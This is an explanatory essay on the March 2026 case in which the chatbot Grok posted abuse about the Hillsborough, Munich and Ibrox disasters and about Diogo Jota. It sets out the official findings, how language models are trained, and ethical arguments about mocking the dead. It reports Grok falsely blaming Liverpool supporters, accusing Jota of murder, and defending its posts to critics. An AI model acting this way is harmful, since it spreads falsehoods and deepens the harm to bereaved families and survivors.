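# How AI chatbots come to produce abuse about real tragedies and named people, and why safeguards fail to stop it

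## The Grok posts of March 2026 and how a chatbot comes to post in public

An AI chatbot is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Most requests are harmless, but some users ask for jokes about a real disaster or insults aimed at a real person, and chatbots sometimes write them. Tragedy abuse is material that mocks, degrades or falsely blames the victims, survivors or bereaved of a real disaster or death. Football supporters have long sung chants of this kind about the dead of rival clubs. With a chatbot, anyone can have such material written on request.

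Grok is the chatbot of xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023. It runs inside X, the social platform formerly called Twitter, as a reply bot that answers in public when a user tags its account in a post. Over the weekend of 7 and 8 March 2026, users asked Grok for "vulgar" posts about football clubs and religions. It published abuse about the disasters at Hillsborough, Heysel, Munich and Ibrox, about the death of the Liverpool player Diogo Jota, and about Islam and Hinduism. Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, the British government condemned the posts, and on Monday 9 March a committee of MPs raised them with an executive of the company.

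### From Saturday to Monday

The football posts were part of a growing trend. Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, reported for Sky News that users had spent several days asking Grok for crude, no-holds-barred comments. Two months earlier, the British government had threatened to ban X because Grok was producing sexualised images of women.

The post that caused most of the anger appeared on Saturday 7 March, according to JOE's *Liverpool launch complaint over despicable post made by X AI bot Grok* (2026). A user had asked for something vulgar about Liverpool and its supporters, naming Hillsborough and Heysel. Grok's public posts that weekend falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough deaths and used derogatory language about the city. On the same Saturday, Musk wrote on X, "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is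 safe." Harris's account does not link this remark to the football posts, and Musk may not have seen them.

The story reached the national press on Sunday 8 March. Empire of the Kop's *Liverpool push for offensive AI posts about Hillsborough to be taken down* (2026) quotes Dan Sheldon of The Athletic, who wrote that both clubs were trying to get posts about Hillsborough, Munich and Jota taken off the platform. Sky News went through Grok's public replies, and Harris found racist profanity about Islam and Hinduism, as well as a reply to an account with Celtic branding that blamed Rangers, Celtic's rivals in Glasgow, for the Ibrox disaster. Rangers and Ofcom, the communications regulator, knew of the posts by then.

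Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) attributed the report of an internal investigation to Sky, said that Reuters could not immediately verify Sky's video, and noted that neither X nor xAI had replied to a request for comment. Sports Illustrated reported that X removed posts about both clubs the same day, so much of what outsiders know about their content comes from journalists' descriptions.

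The same day, a spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and contrary to British values and decency. The department gave these words to Sky News and the BBC, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion* records. The spokesperson added that chatbots which let users share content fall under the Online Safety Act, Britain's main statute on internet services, and must prevent illegal material, including hatred and abuse. The spokesperson did not say that the posts about Hillsborough or Munich broke any law.

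When users objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok posted replies defending it in the same thread. Elliott quotes two of these replies in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, written for the radio station LBC. In one, Grok wrote that abuse of football supporters was not hate speech under British law, because supporters are not a protected group. In the other, after the exchange had turned to the prosecution of fans for tragedy chanting, it described the post as an "exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter".

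Parliament was able to question X about the posts on Monday 9 March, two days after they appeared, partly by chance. The Foreign Affairs Committee of the House of Commons had already arranged a hearing on foreign disinformation with witnesses from Meta, TikTok and X. One member, Edward Morello, brought up the sexualised images. The chair, Emily Thornberry, then spoke of "the most appalling and offensive messages to Hillsborough victims". Wifredo Fernández, who works on government affairs for X, conceded that some of the responses had been unacceptable. Sky's report, Carroll (2026), is headlined *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*, but "grilled" is stronger than the transcript supports. In the transcript, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Hillsborough posts take up one intervention by the chair and a two-sentence answer,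 after which Thornberry changed the subject.

### The disasters and the official findings

Readers outside Britain may not know these events, and the question of who was to blame has a different answer in each.

The Hillsborough disaster happened on 15 April 1989 at Sheffield Wednesday's ground, at the start of an FA Cup semi-final between Liverpool and Nottingham Forest. Police opened an exit gate to relieve crowding outside, supporters walked down a tunnel into standing pens that were already full, and the crush killed 97 people. Police blamed Liverpool supporters, who they said were drunk and violent, and The Sun printed the allegations under the headline "The Truth". The first inquests returned verdicts of accidental death. The families of the dead campaigned against the verdicts and the police account for more than two decades, until the High Court quashed the verdicts in 2012.

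New inquests followed, and in April 2016 the jury concluded, by seven votes to two, that the victims had been unlawfully killed. In answer to a separate question from the coroner, the jurors found that supporters' behaviour had not caused or contributed to the dangerous situation at the turnstiles. This finding makes the claim in Grok's post false as a matter of public record, and it appears many times in the training data of any model that can describe the disaster.

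Some coverage of the Grok affair overstated the verdict in the other direction. DIGIT, a Scottish technology site, wrote that the inquest found the fans "unlawfully killed by police". To conclude that the fans were unlawfully killed, the jurors had to be sure that the police officer in command of the match was responsible for gross negligence manslaughter. But an inquest decides how people died and cannot convict anyone, and a criminal jury acquitted that officer in 2019.

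The death toll is 96 in accounts of the 2016 inquest verdict and 97 in counts made since the summer of 2021, and both numbers are right for their date. The 96th victim died in 1993 after almost four years without regaining consciousness. The 97th, Andrew Devine, suffered severe brain damage in the crush and died in July 2021, and the coroner ruled that he too was unlawfully killed.

Liverpool supporters charged at a neighbouring section of the Heysel Stadium in Brussels on 29 May 1985, before the European Cup final against Juventus. People fled towards a wall, which collapsed, and 39 died, most of them Italian. In 1989 a Belgian court convicted fourteen Liverpool supporters of manslaughter and also found fault with the organisation and policing of the match. A post that mentions Heysel and Hillsborough together, as the user's request did, makes it easy for readers to wrongly blame Liverpool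 supporters for Hillsborough as well.

The Munich air disaster happened on 6 February 1958, when a plane carrying Manchester United home from a European Cup tie in Belgrade stopped in Munich to refuel and crashed on its third attempt to take off. Yardbarker recounts that 20 of the 44 people on board died at the scene and three later in hospital. Eight of the 23 dead were players. West German investigators blamed the captain for failing to clear ice from the wings, but a British inquiry cleared him in 1969 and attributed the crash to slush on the runway.

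Sixty-six people died at Ibrox, the home of Rangers, on 2 January 1971, in a crush on a stairway as the crowd left a match against Celtic. DIGIT lists Grok's reply on Ibrox among the chatbot's factual errors, next to its reply on Hillsborough. Unlike the Hillsborough reply, though, the statement that Rangers bore responsibility is defensible, because in 1974 a Scottish sheriff, ruling on a damages claim by a victim's widow, held the club at fault over the safety of the stairway. It is still abuse when a chatbot says this as a taunt because a rival's supporter asked for vulgarity, and a check for factual accuracy would not catch it.

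The posts appeared eight months after Diogo Jota died. The Portuguese forward, who was 28, and his brother André Silva, also a professional footballer, died on 3 July 2025 when their car left a motorway in the Spanish province of Zamora and caught fire. Spanish police said a tyre had apparently burst while the car was overtaking. Jota had married less than two weeks earlier and left three young children.

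### How a language model writes

Grok's answers come from a large language model, a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to follow the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A chatbot writes everything, including recipes and slurs, by repeating this calculation.

Developers produce such a model in two broad stages. In the first they gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the open internet, and set a computer to work on it. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers with random values. The computer feeds it a passage, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, and compares the result with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the right token:

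error = −ln *p*

The error is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The computer then shifts all the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next passage. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and the style of every kind of writer common in the collection.

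That formula has no term for truth, so a model lowers its error by predicting a false sentence in a tabloid just as it does by predicting a true one in a coroner's report. The old police account of Hillsborough appears throughout the written record, in the newspapers of 1989, in abuse from rival supporters, and in the many articles that quote it to refute it. A model trained on that record can continue a text in the style of any of these sources. TechRadar gives a similar explanation for Grok's vulgar posts. It says that the training data include crude online discussion, and that a user who pushes the model towards such language gets it back. This is sound as a general account, but diagnosing the particular posts would take evidence from inside xAI.

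The second stage turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers show the model many examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human raters or other models prefer. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers add requests the model should decline, paired with suitable refusals, until it is likely to decline similar requests. The model still retains what it learned in the first stage about how people insult one another, and the second stage only makes that knowledge less likely to appear in its answers.

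After training, the developer puts the model to use in a phase engineers call inference, when the numbers set during training normally stay fixed. The model receives the user's request, computes probabilities for the first token of the answer, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. This process includes no check that the finished sentence is true or decent. A developer may have a second program inspect the answer before anyone sees it, or connect the model to a search engine so that it can use current pages.

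A chatbot's model rarely receives the user's request alone. The request usually follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the chatbot. The system prompt may set the chatbot's name, its tone, the subjects it should avoid and the length of its answers, and users do not normally see it. An operator can change how a chatbot behaves within minutes by rewriting the system prompt, without any new training, so the same model may be polite in a bank's help window and crude on a social platform. Developers train models to give these instructions priority over what users ask. But the instructions, like the rest of the text, only make some continuations more likely and others less likely, and a request that strongly favors a different response can sometimes outweigh them.

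Grok's system prompt that weekend is directly relevant to the case, but there is little public evidence of what it contained. Seven weeks later, Fernández (2026) wrote to MPs in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* that xAI's system prompts enforce a "basic refusal policy" covering requests that indicate an intent to cause serious harm. A request for rude remarks about a football club may not indicate such intent to a model. The company's public image also suggested a permissive chatbot. Musk had wanted an AI with a "rebellious streak", as Gerut (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, and TechRadar describes Grok as a product marketed on its lack of propriety.

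### From a tag to a public post

An ordinary chatbot app shows an abusive answer only to the person who asked for it. To harm anyone else with it, that person has to copy the text and publish it, usually under their own name or a pseudonym.

A reply bot removes that step. The user tags Grok in a post on X with a request. Software on the platform passes the post to the model, along with the system prompt and usually some of the surrounding conversation. It then publishes the model's answer as a reply from Grok's account, and no employee has to approve it. Anyone who opens the thread can read the reply, and other users can repost it, take a screenshot or send it to the people it mocks.

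That division of labour suited the people who made the requests. They were anonymous, according to Sports Illustrated, and set out to offend the supporters of the two clubs. Their own posts contained a crude instruction and the names of some disasters, while the abuse appeared under the name of a well-known commercial product. The division of labour also explains why Grok went on to argue with its critics. A reply on X normally includes the handle of the account it answers, so an angry reply to one of Grok's posts can reach the model as a new request.

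Fernández told the Foreign Affairs Committee that X had recently barred outside developers from programming automated replies unless a user specifically mentions the bot's account. This works well enough against spam, because it spares people replies from bots they never called. It does not protect the people a reply is about, such as the Hillsborough families, who had not tagged anyone.

### Who owned and ran Grok and X

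In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, which meant that one company owned both the chatbot and the platform. On 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI. Gerut gives the reported value of the combined business as $1.25 trillion. Musk was chief executive of both SpaceX and xAI. News reports on the weekend of the posts simplified the ownership. Sky Sports, for example, described xAI and X as two companies that Musk owned.

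When Grok's account published the posts in March, the model's developer, the account's operator and the platform's owner all belonged to a single group. The prospectus SpaceX later filed for its share sale groups computing capacity, Grok and X into one "AI segment". It describes X as a "distribution and data engine" for the group's AI, and notes that X's count of daily posts may include AI-generated ones.

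X's letter to MPs divides the companies' roles differently. Fernández, writing on X Corp. letterhead, refers to "xAI's @Grok account" and says that its posts must obey X's rules like any other content. He reports only what X "understands" xAI to have done about safeguards inside the model, as if xAI were an outside supplier. He also names a third company, X Internet Unlimited Company, whose board has final responsibility for compliance with British law.

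## What counts as abuse of the dead, the bereaved and named people

Elliott quoted Grok's argument that football supporters are not a protected group. The argument is roughly right about hate speech, but hate speech is only one kind of abuse, and most of what Grok wrote about football that weekend falls into other categories.

### Definitions and their neighbours

Tragedy abuse covers both mockery and false blame of victims, survivors and the bereaved, whoever or whatever produces the text. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, treats it more narrowly. Its guidance of August 2023 deals with fans who sing, chant or gesture "offensive messages" about disasters involving players or fans. Its examples include Hillsborough, Munich, the Bradford fire and the plane crash that killed the footballer Emiliano Sala. This focus on fans suits the policing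 of crowds but not the assessment of chatbot output. The word "offensive" also describes an audience's reaction, so deciding whether a text was abuse would require finding out how many people took offence.

Whether something counts as mockery depends on the meaning its audience will take from it. It need not make a factual claim or name the disaster. At Old Trafford in March 2024, an Everton supporter made a hand gesture at the home crowd and later accepted it could refer to the Munich disaster. A court sentenced him, and the CPS counts the case as tragedy chanting. Rival supporters also sing at Liverpool fans that they are "always the victims". The Irish Times' *The suffering of families and survivors is not football banter* (2023) reports that the singers insist this has nothing to do with Hillsborough, and that the journalist Tony Evans considers it an obvious dog whistle.

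Abuse of a named individual is material that degrades an identifiable real person or falsely accuses them of something discreditable. The person need not be named, since "the captain of the plane" identifies one person. Mockery alone does not count as abuse, because that definition would include ordinary political cartoons. Victims and the bereaved have a stronger claim to be left alone than politicians, who are usually mocked for something they did rather than something that happened to them.

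Hate speech attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. *How do football fans experience online abuse?* (Kearns, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one part of online abuse, a wider category that includes hatred unrelated to any protected characteristic. Some relatives want the definition widened. Charlotte Hennessy, who was six when her father died at Hillsborough, launched a petition in April 2023 to make tragedy chanting a hate crime, and more than 15,000 people signed it within weeks. Grok's abuse of Islam and Hinduism fits the current definition of hate speech and its abuse of the Hillsborough dead does not, but this doesn't mean that either was worse.

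Defamation is a false claim that damages a particular person's reputation. It can be polite, and in English law only the living can sue over it. Misinformation is a false statement of fact that circulates as true. A chatbot that dates the Heysel disaster to 1986 instead of 1985 misinforms its reader without abusing anyone. Satire ridicules people to criticise them, usually through exaggeration that the audience recognises. Bad taste breaks conventions on what people may joke about and when, but it need not degrade anyone. Survivors of a disaster, for example, sometimes make jokes among themselves that would appal an outsider.

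One text can fall under several of these headings. Grok's Hillsborough reply was both tragedy abuse and misinformation, because it mocked the victims and blamed Liverpool supporters for the deaths, which the jury at the second inquests had rejected. It was hardly defamation, because it accused a crowd of thousands rather than a particular person. According to Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes*, a user asked Grok for a vulgar roast of Diogo Jota, calling him his brother's killer, and Grok's reply accused Jota of murdering his brother. That reply mocked a dead man, falsely accused a named person and spread misinformation about a car accident, and it would be a clear case of defamation if Jota were alive. The Ibrox reply was tragedy abuse without any clear misinformation.

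The mockery in the Hillsborough post depends on the false claim that the supporters were to blame. The 2016 verdicts officially established that this claim was false. Louise Brookes, whose brother Andrew died at Hillsborough aged 26, told The Irish Times that online trolling grew worse after the verdicts because people who could no longer believe the lies about Liverpool fans "became even more cruel".

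### The argument that mocking the dead wrongs nobody

Many of the people Grok mocked are dead, and according to an argument that goes back to Epicurus, nothing can hurt them now. The argument runs as follows.

1. An act wrongs someone only if it has a victim.
2. Nobody can be the victim of an act that cannot affect them.
3. Nothing that happens after a person's death can affect that person, who no longer exists.
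4. Therefore mocking the dead does not wrong the dead.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that such mockery does not wrong the dead. To show that it wrongs nobody, one must also show that it does not wrong the living, which is a separate and much less plausible claim.

The American philosopher Ernest Partridge made the best-known modern defence of the third step in 1981. *The interests of the dead* reconstructs his argument that an interest needs someone to hold it, and death removes that person, so no interests remain. On this view, saying that we have duties to the dead amounts to the absurd claim that "We owe X to P, and there is no P."

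Critics often start with the second step, because people can be worse off without feeling anything. Thomas Nagel argued that friends who betray a man have done something bad to him even if he never finds out. Joel Feinberg imagined someone spreading a libel about him in a remote part of the country, where hundreds of strangers come to despise him without his ever hearing of it. If that harms him while he is alive, it is hard to see why it wouldn't after his death. Partridge accepted the comparison and reluctantly concluded that a libel that never affects its target's life in any way harms nobody, living or dead. Geoffrey Scarre, in *Speaking of the Dead* (2012), instead rejects the comparison because the betrayed man still exists, even if he doesn't know about the betrayal, while the dead do not.

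In 1984, Feinberg and another American philosopher, George Pitcher, proposed instead that posthumous slander harms the person who was once alive, whom the literature calls the ante-mortem person. Scarre illustrates this with a Professor Jones, who spends his career earning a name for integrity, and a jealous Dr Smith, who waits until Jones is dead and then accuses him of faking his data. If people believe Smith, then on this view Jones was pursuing a project that would fail, and he was worse off for it during the years in which he cared about it. This doesn't require the slander to change the past, just as a student who fails an exam turns out to have studied in vain, although failing didn't change the evenings he spent studying.

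Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* compares this to reaching back through the decades to punch one's great-grandfather on the nose. The comparison is unfair because the view does not need backward causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, last updated July 2026) contains better objections. David Velleman holds that later events cannot settle how well a person is doing now, because that is a fact about the present. Partridge holds that thwarting a desire can harm people only while they still have it, and the dead have no desires. Derek Parfit replied to this line of objection that some desires do not depend on the person continuing to have them. A mother who wants her child to flourish after her death, for example, does not want this only for as long as she is alive to want it. A philosopher who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter will reject the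 whole approach, because nothing can now change the amount of pleasure in a finished life.

Even if one accepts Feinberg and Pitcher's view, it fits some of Grok's posts better than others. It suits the accusation against Jota, a public man who very probably cared what people would think of him, but it suits plain mockery less well. Smith damages Jones's project only if people believe him, and mockery that everyone recognises as mockery may not change a reputation. To explain the harm of mockery, one would have to credit the dead with a broader wish, such as the wish not to be an object of contempt. Some victims may never have formed either wish. Scraton (2013), in *The legacy of Hillsborough*, tells of Adam Spearritt, who was 14 when he died in the crush as his father tried to protect him. A boy of 14 may not have thought about his posthumous reputation. Scarre accepts that people who do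 not care what anyone will say about them after death cannot be harmed in this way, but it would be odd if that made abusing Adam more acceptable than abusing a vain politician.

This is why some philosophers separate wronging people from harming them. Pitcher opened his article with the claim that the dead can be wronged, using the example of a promise, and Hauskeller (2017) remarks that this is less controversial than the claim that they can be harmed. Immanuel Kant thought that anyone who takes away the good name of a person who lived well wrongs that person, even after death. Scarre leans the same way, suggesting that whoever tells a degrading lie about another moral agent fails to treat that agent with due respect, even if the agent is indifferent. This view would protect Adam Spearritt. It would also protect the Munich dead of 1958, since Scarre argues that the claim to respect does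 not weaken with time, and that a scandalous tale about Princess Diana is no worse in itself than one about Cleopatra.

Kant offers no proof that the moral law reaches past the end of life. He calls this strange but undeniable, and says that nobody can deduce how it is possible. Scarre notes that a sceptic will suspect nobody can prove it because it is false. Scarre avoids the problem by holding that respect is owed to the person as they were when alive, which reopens the dispute over ante-mortem persons.

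Partridge believed that the dead are beyond harm, but he still thought it wrong to defame them. He argued that living people care how others will speak of them after they die, and that they all benefit from a kind of social contract that protects everyone's name. Scarre objects that this only gives us a reason to be careful how we speak about the dead for the sake of the living, and doesn't show why the dead themselves matter. His objection is fair as metaphysics, but a reason to be careful is enough for anyone deciding what a chatbot should write about the dead.

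The most direct reply to the claim that mocking the dead wrongs nobody is that it can hurt the bereaved. Scarre agrees that it is cruel to malign a dead scientist within his widow's hearing, but insists that her pain is separate from the wrong done to her husband. Relying on the family's pain also leaves people whose mourners are all dead, such as Richard III, without protection, and it makes the wrong depend on whether the family finds out. And distress alone can't explain the wrong, since a truthful verdict can distress a family just as much.

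Whether the dead can be harmed matters less in the case of Hillsborough than these debates suggest. A post that blames Liverpool supporters for the crush accuses the survivors as well as the dead, because they stood in the same crowd, and the accusation can harm survivors who are still alive.

### Harm and offence

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the first volume of his study of what the criminal law may forbid, Feinberg defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, such as their health, livelihood or good name. The second volume, *Offense to Others* (1985), deals with offence, which includes disgust, embarrassment, indignation and other states that people dislike but that pass without much effect on their interests. For example, a man suffers an offence if he has to sit beside a loud drunk on a bus, and a harm if the drunk breaks his arm.

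Writers who object to official action against tragedy abuse tend to treat it as a matter of offence. Spiked's *English football's new blasphemy laws* (2023) accepts that chants about Hillsborough and Munich are offensive and meant to be, but denies that this should make anyone a criminal. Reason calls the posts that users got from Grok crude, but defends people's freedom to be tasteless.

Feinberg thought offence could be more than trivial. He considered how intense it is, how long it lasts, how many people feel it and how easily they could have avoided it. He weighed these against the value of the conduct and whether the person acted out of spite. He also gave great weight to free expression, and thought an offensive opinion was practically immune if put calmly. The requests to Grok do badly by these measures because they expressed hardly any opinion, and the users, who meant to offend,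 could have had the same text in a private chat window, where no family would see it.

Feinberg also described "profound offence", which people feel merely from knowing that something is happening, such as the desecration of a corpse. Mockery of the dead comes close to this. A relative can be troubled just by knowing that such posts exist, so advice to look away does not help much.

But this assumes that the posts only offend. If mockery makes bereaved people ill, it sets back their interests, and so harms them by Feinberg's own definition, whatever one thinks about the interests of the dead.

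### What mockery does to families and survivors

Brookes said she argued with trolls from morning until night. Her depression and anxiety grew worse, she had panic attacks, and at one stage she wanted to take her own life because she dreaded what she would find online each day. She later recovered to some extent. Scott Hartley, a football coach who was 15 when he was in the crowd at Hillsborough, told Cardiff Journalism (2025) that the chants made him relive the crush: "I'm back there again, fighting for my life." He had years of post-traumatic stress, and a survivors' charity eventually paid for weekly therapy.

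These two accounts describe illness, which is much more serious than indignation. Both come from people who chose to speak to journalists, and those whom the chants hurt less may have had no reason to. Brookes believes that online comments have driven some survivors to suicide. That may be true, but it would be very hard to establish in any particular case. In The Independent's *Full toll of lives claimed by the Hillsborough Disaster*, Scraton, who led the research for the independent panel on the disaster, says he cannot put a number on the people who died as a direct result of what they went through at the ground or afterwards.

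False blame seems to have added to the families' suffering from the night of the Hillsborough disaster. Police took parents to identify their children's bodies and then asked whether the dead had been drinking. Barry Devonside told Scraton that it felt like an interrogation, "like we had done something terribly wrong". Police asked some families which pub they had stopped at on the way. Scraton has worked with the bereaved families' support group since 1990 and sympathises with them, but a social worker and a senior ambulance officer who were in the room also objected to the questioning. A sociologist who studied the coverage of the twentieth anniversary told The42, an Irish news site, that much of the continuing suffering was related to the blaming of the victims and their families. A chatbot that makes the accusation in 2026 is repeating what these families have heard since that night.

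The nearest thing to a systematic study of such abuse is *I Wish You Had Died on Utøya* (Glad, Dyb and colleagues, 2024), which covers survivors of the terrorist attack on a political youth camp on the Norwegian island of Utøya on 22 July 2011. The researchers interviewed 289 survivors about eight and a half years later and asked about any hate speech and threats since the attack. The phrase in the title is a plain example of tragedy abuse. Survivors reported fear and anger, and some withdrew from social life and politics, though the researchers also found some robustness. Science Norway's *Survivors from the Utøya massacre still struggle with trauma*, on research by Dyb's group, reports that one in three survivors had met threats or hate speech, and that more than a third still had symptoms of post-traumatic stress ten years after the attack. These figures do not show that the abuse caused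 the symptoms, since the massacre itself could explain them. The survivors were also young, politically active and often in the news, which would attract hostility to anyone.

Research on football fans offers a larger sample but is less directly relevant. Kearns and colleagues surveyed 2,011 fans in Britain and Ireland in January 2024, through a panel company that filled quotas for age, gender, region and ethnicity. Nearly 73 per cent said that other fans had abused them online. Of these, 83 per cent reported an effect on their mental well-being, and almost as many respondents, 82.6 per cent, reported an effect from seeing others abused. The last figure is more relevant here because the bereaved mostly come across posts not addressed to them.

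Both percentages overstate the effect somewhat, because they include people who called it "slightly significant", about a fifth in each case. The share who called it very or extremely significant was 36 per cent for abuse received and 30 per cent for abuse witnessed. The questions also asked about an impact on well-being without specifying whether it was good or bad. The researchers read it as negative, which is plausible but not certain. The larger problem is that the survey's list of types of abuse, which runs from insults and threats of violence to conspiracy theories, does not include mockery of a disaster. Nor did the survey look at bereaved people separately. It supports the general point that hostile posts harm people's well-being, but it does not show how much worse the harm is when the post is about a relative who has died.

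Trauma research suggests a mechanism. Psychologists use the term social acknowledgment for how far survivors feel that the people around them, and society at large, recognise what they went through. *The relationship between social acknowledgment and prolonged grief symptoms* divides it into recognition as a survivor, disapproval by the family and general disapproval by society. Survivors who meet disapproval tend to have worse post-traumatic stress. *Healthcare Workers and COVID-19-Related Moral Injury* reviews several studies of this link. In one, Red Cross volunteers who had chronic symptoms after an earthquake in Indonesia felt less acknowledged than those who coped well. In another, which followed victims of crime over time, a lack of acknowledgment predicted an increase in symptoms. *Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms Among Polyvictimized Women in the Colombian Armed Conflict* found that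 general disapproval strengthened the link between discrimination and every group of symptoms the researchers measured.

A stream of public jokes about a disaster looks like concentrated general disapproval, so it would probably do similar damage. This is an inference, because none of these studies looked at jokes. People in a bad state may also notice more disapproval, which would explain part of the correlation.

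*Suicide Exposure in a Polymediated Age* contains some interview evidence about strangers who comment on a recent death. A bereaved mother described people who had not known her son airing their opinions about him online without considering that his family could read them. They "don't know the effect it can have", she said. Social media also brought people in the study consolation and practical help. Eight months after Jota's death, his family were in a position much like this mother's, with a far larger audience.

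There is good evidence that public mockery can seriously harm some bereaved people. Nobody has measured how often it does, or how much a single post adds to what families already endure. Researchers studying abuse by chatbots also need to find out whether survivors find an insult from a machine easier or harder to dismiss than one from a person. It may be harder because a chatbot can sound as authoritative as a reference work and keep producing insults indefinitely.

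### Hard cases

Satire is the most contested edge case for this definition. Suppose a comedian writes a sketch about the police officer in command at Hillsborough. As Scraton recounts, that officer ordered a gate opened and then let football officials believe that fans had forced their way in. A sketch in which he blames the crowd for ever more absurd things would not be abuse, even if it named him and was merciless, because it would ridicule something he did. It would neither degrade him for what he is nor accuse him falsely. If the sketch mocked the people in the pens, it would be tragedy abuse, even though it was also about the officer. If it claimed in earnest that he killed for pleasure, it would be a false accusation, even if it were labelled satire.

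Grok's description of its own post as an "exaggerated response" fails on the same ground, because exaggeration starts from something true and the accusation against Liverpool supporters was false. Fiction is a subtler case. Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus* presents the composer Antonio Salieri as the jealous murderer of Mozart, with no basis in fact, and many people now know him only for that. Scarre calls this cavalier and doubts that entertainment justifies slandering the dead. Theatre audiences at least know they are watching a play, whereas it is much harder for readers to tell whether a reply is meant as fact when it comes from an account that also answers factual questions.

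Historians often write harsh things about the dead without abusing them. Although Kant was concerned with honour, he accepted well-founded accusations against the dead and rejected the maxim that one should speak only good of them. Writing that a charge by Liverpool supporters led to the deaths at Heysel, as a Belgian court found, is not abuse, even though it may pain some Liverpool families.

The definition needs some tightening, however, because read literally it covers the West German investigators' report on the Munich disaster, which wrongly blamed a captain who had survived the crash. The investigators made an honest mistake while doing their job, and that should not count as abuse. False blame is abuse only when someone asserts it against the established record or without caring whether it is true, as when someone in 2026 blames the Hillsborough disaster on the supporters.

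A newspaper that quotes an abusive chant to report what a crowd sang is not itself committing abuse, even if it prints the chant in full. Philosophers distinguish between using words, as the crowd did, and mentioning them, as the newspaper does. The words may still hurt a survivor who reads them, so defining abuse by the distress it causes would condemn the report along with the chant. Editors usually describe such material or cut it short, which is considerate. The distinction between use and mention becomes less clear when the quotation is a pretext, as when an account posts page after page of "shocking" jokes with a word of disapproval at the top.

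Similarly, a moderator might ask a chatbot for examples of tragedy abuse to train colleagues or test a filter. The chatbot could give her the same sentences a troll wants, but they mock nobody while they stay in her files. They become abuse when someone puts them in front of an audience as a taunt. A reply bot does this by answering, whatever the reason for the request, because its answers are public. Whether a text is abuse therefore sometimes depends on who will read it and whether they will read it as an example or a taunt.

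A comic roast, in which friends and comedians insult a celebrity, is not abuse because the celebrity has agreed to it. Feinberg gave no weight to offence that a person has voluntarily accepted. The consent covers only the celebrity and the kind of joke that he or she could expect, so it does not extend to jokes about the celebrity's late mother or to an invented crime that viewers might believe. The user who wanted abuse about Jota also asked for a roast, but Jota had never agreed to one and, because he was dead, no longer could.

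## How a request becomes abuse: what the user supplies and what the model adds

One user asked Grok to roast Diogo Jota and included a false accusation, and Grok wrote the insults. Other users that weekend seem to have supplied less and still got abuse. Explaining an abusive answer requires separating the user's request from the effects of the model's training, the operator's instructions and the surrounding conversation.

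After training, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and that probability depends on all the text it receives:

p(answer given system prompt, thread, request)

The thread is the conversation that leads up to the request, which on X may include posts by strangers and earlier replies from Grok. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the probability of the first token given those texts, times the probability of the second token given the same texts and the first token, and so on. Early tokens therefore affect the rest of the answer a good deal. For example, an answer that opens with a swear word is unlikely to continue with a measured account of the 2016 inquests.

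The post that appears on X is normally drawn at random from this distribution, so when two users send identical words, one may get a refusal and the other a taunt. The user writes the request, the operator writes the system prompt, and anyone may have written the thread. Training determines how the model turns these texts into probabilities, so part of the cause exists before any of them are written.

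### Insults and debunked stories in the training text

Developers train all large models on online text that contains plenty of insults. xAI also trained Grok partly on X posts, according to Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Rival football supporters taunt one another on X every week, so those posts probably include a good deal of tragedy abuse.

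In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were politically incorrect but factually true, which he planned to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It isn't publicly known how many of these replies, if any, xAI used.

A model learns more from such text than a stock of separate sentences. It also learns which claims go with which manner of writing. An invented example shows why this matters for Hillsborough. Suppose that 2 per cent of the passages about the disaster in the training text are taunts by rival supporters, and that 90 per cent of the taunts blame the Liverpool crowd. Suppose that 5 per cent of all the other passages, mostly old newspaper reports, blame the crowd too. A model that imitated a passage picked at random would then blame the crowd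 with a probability of

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or about 7 per cent. Now a user asks for something vulgar about Liverpool supporters. Few coroners or historians write like that, so the request makes it much more likely that the text to come is a taunt. If that likelihood rises from 2 per cent to 90 per cent, the probability of false blame becomes

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.815

The user in this example asked only for a tone and made no claim about who was to blame. The model adds the false claim because that claim and that tone so often occur together in its training text. A request for crude language about a disaster tends to change an answer's factual claims as well as its vocabulary, although real models don't sort passages into two bins and later training can weaken the connection.

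### The reward for complying and the reward for refusing

The second stage of training is supposed to stop this, but it trains the model both to help users and to refuse some of their requests, and these aims conflict whenever someone asks for something nasty. A toy calculation, again with invented numbers, shows one possible result.

Let an answer that complies earn 1 point for giving the user what he wanted, less a penalty for harm. Graders put the harm of the answer at 0.6, and the developer multiplies this by a safety weight *w*, which expresses how much harm counts against helpfulness. A refusal earns 0.3, because it is polite and harmless but no use to the person who asked. Training pushes the model towards complying as long as

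1 − 0.6*w* > 0.3

which holds while *w* is below 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17. With a weight of 1, complying scores 0.4 and refusing 0.3, so the model learns to write the taunt.

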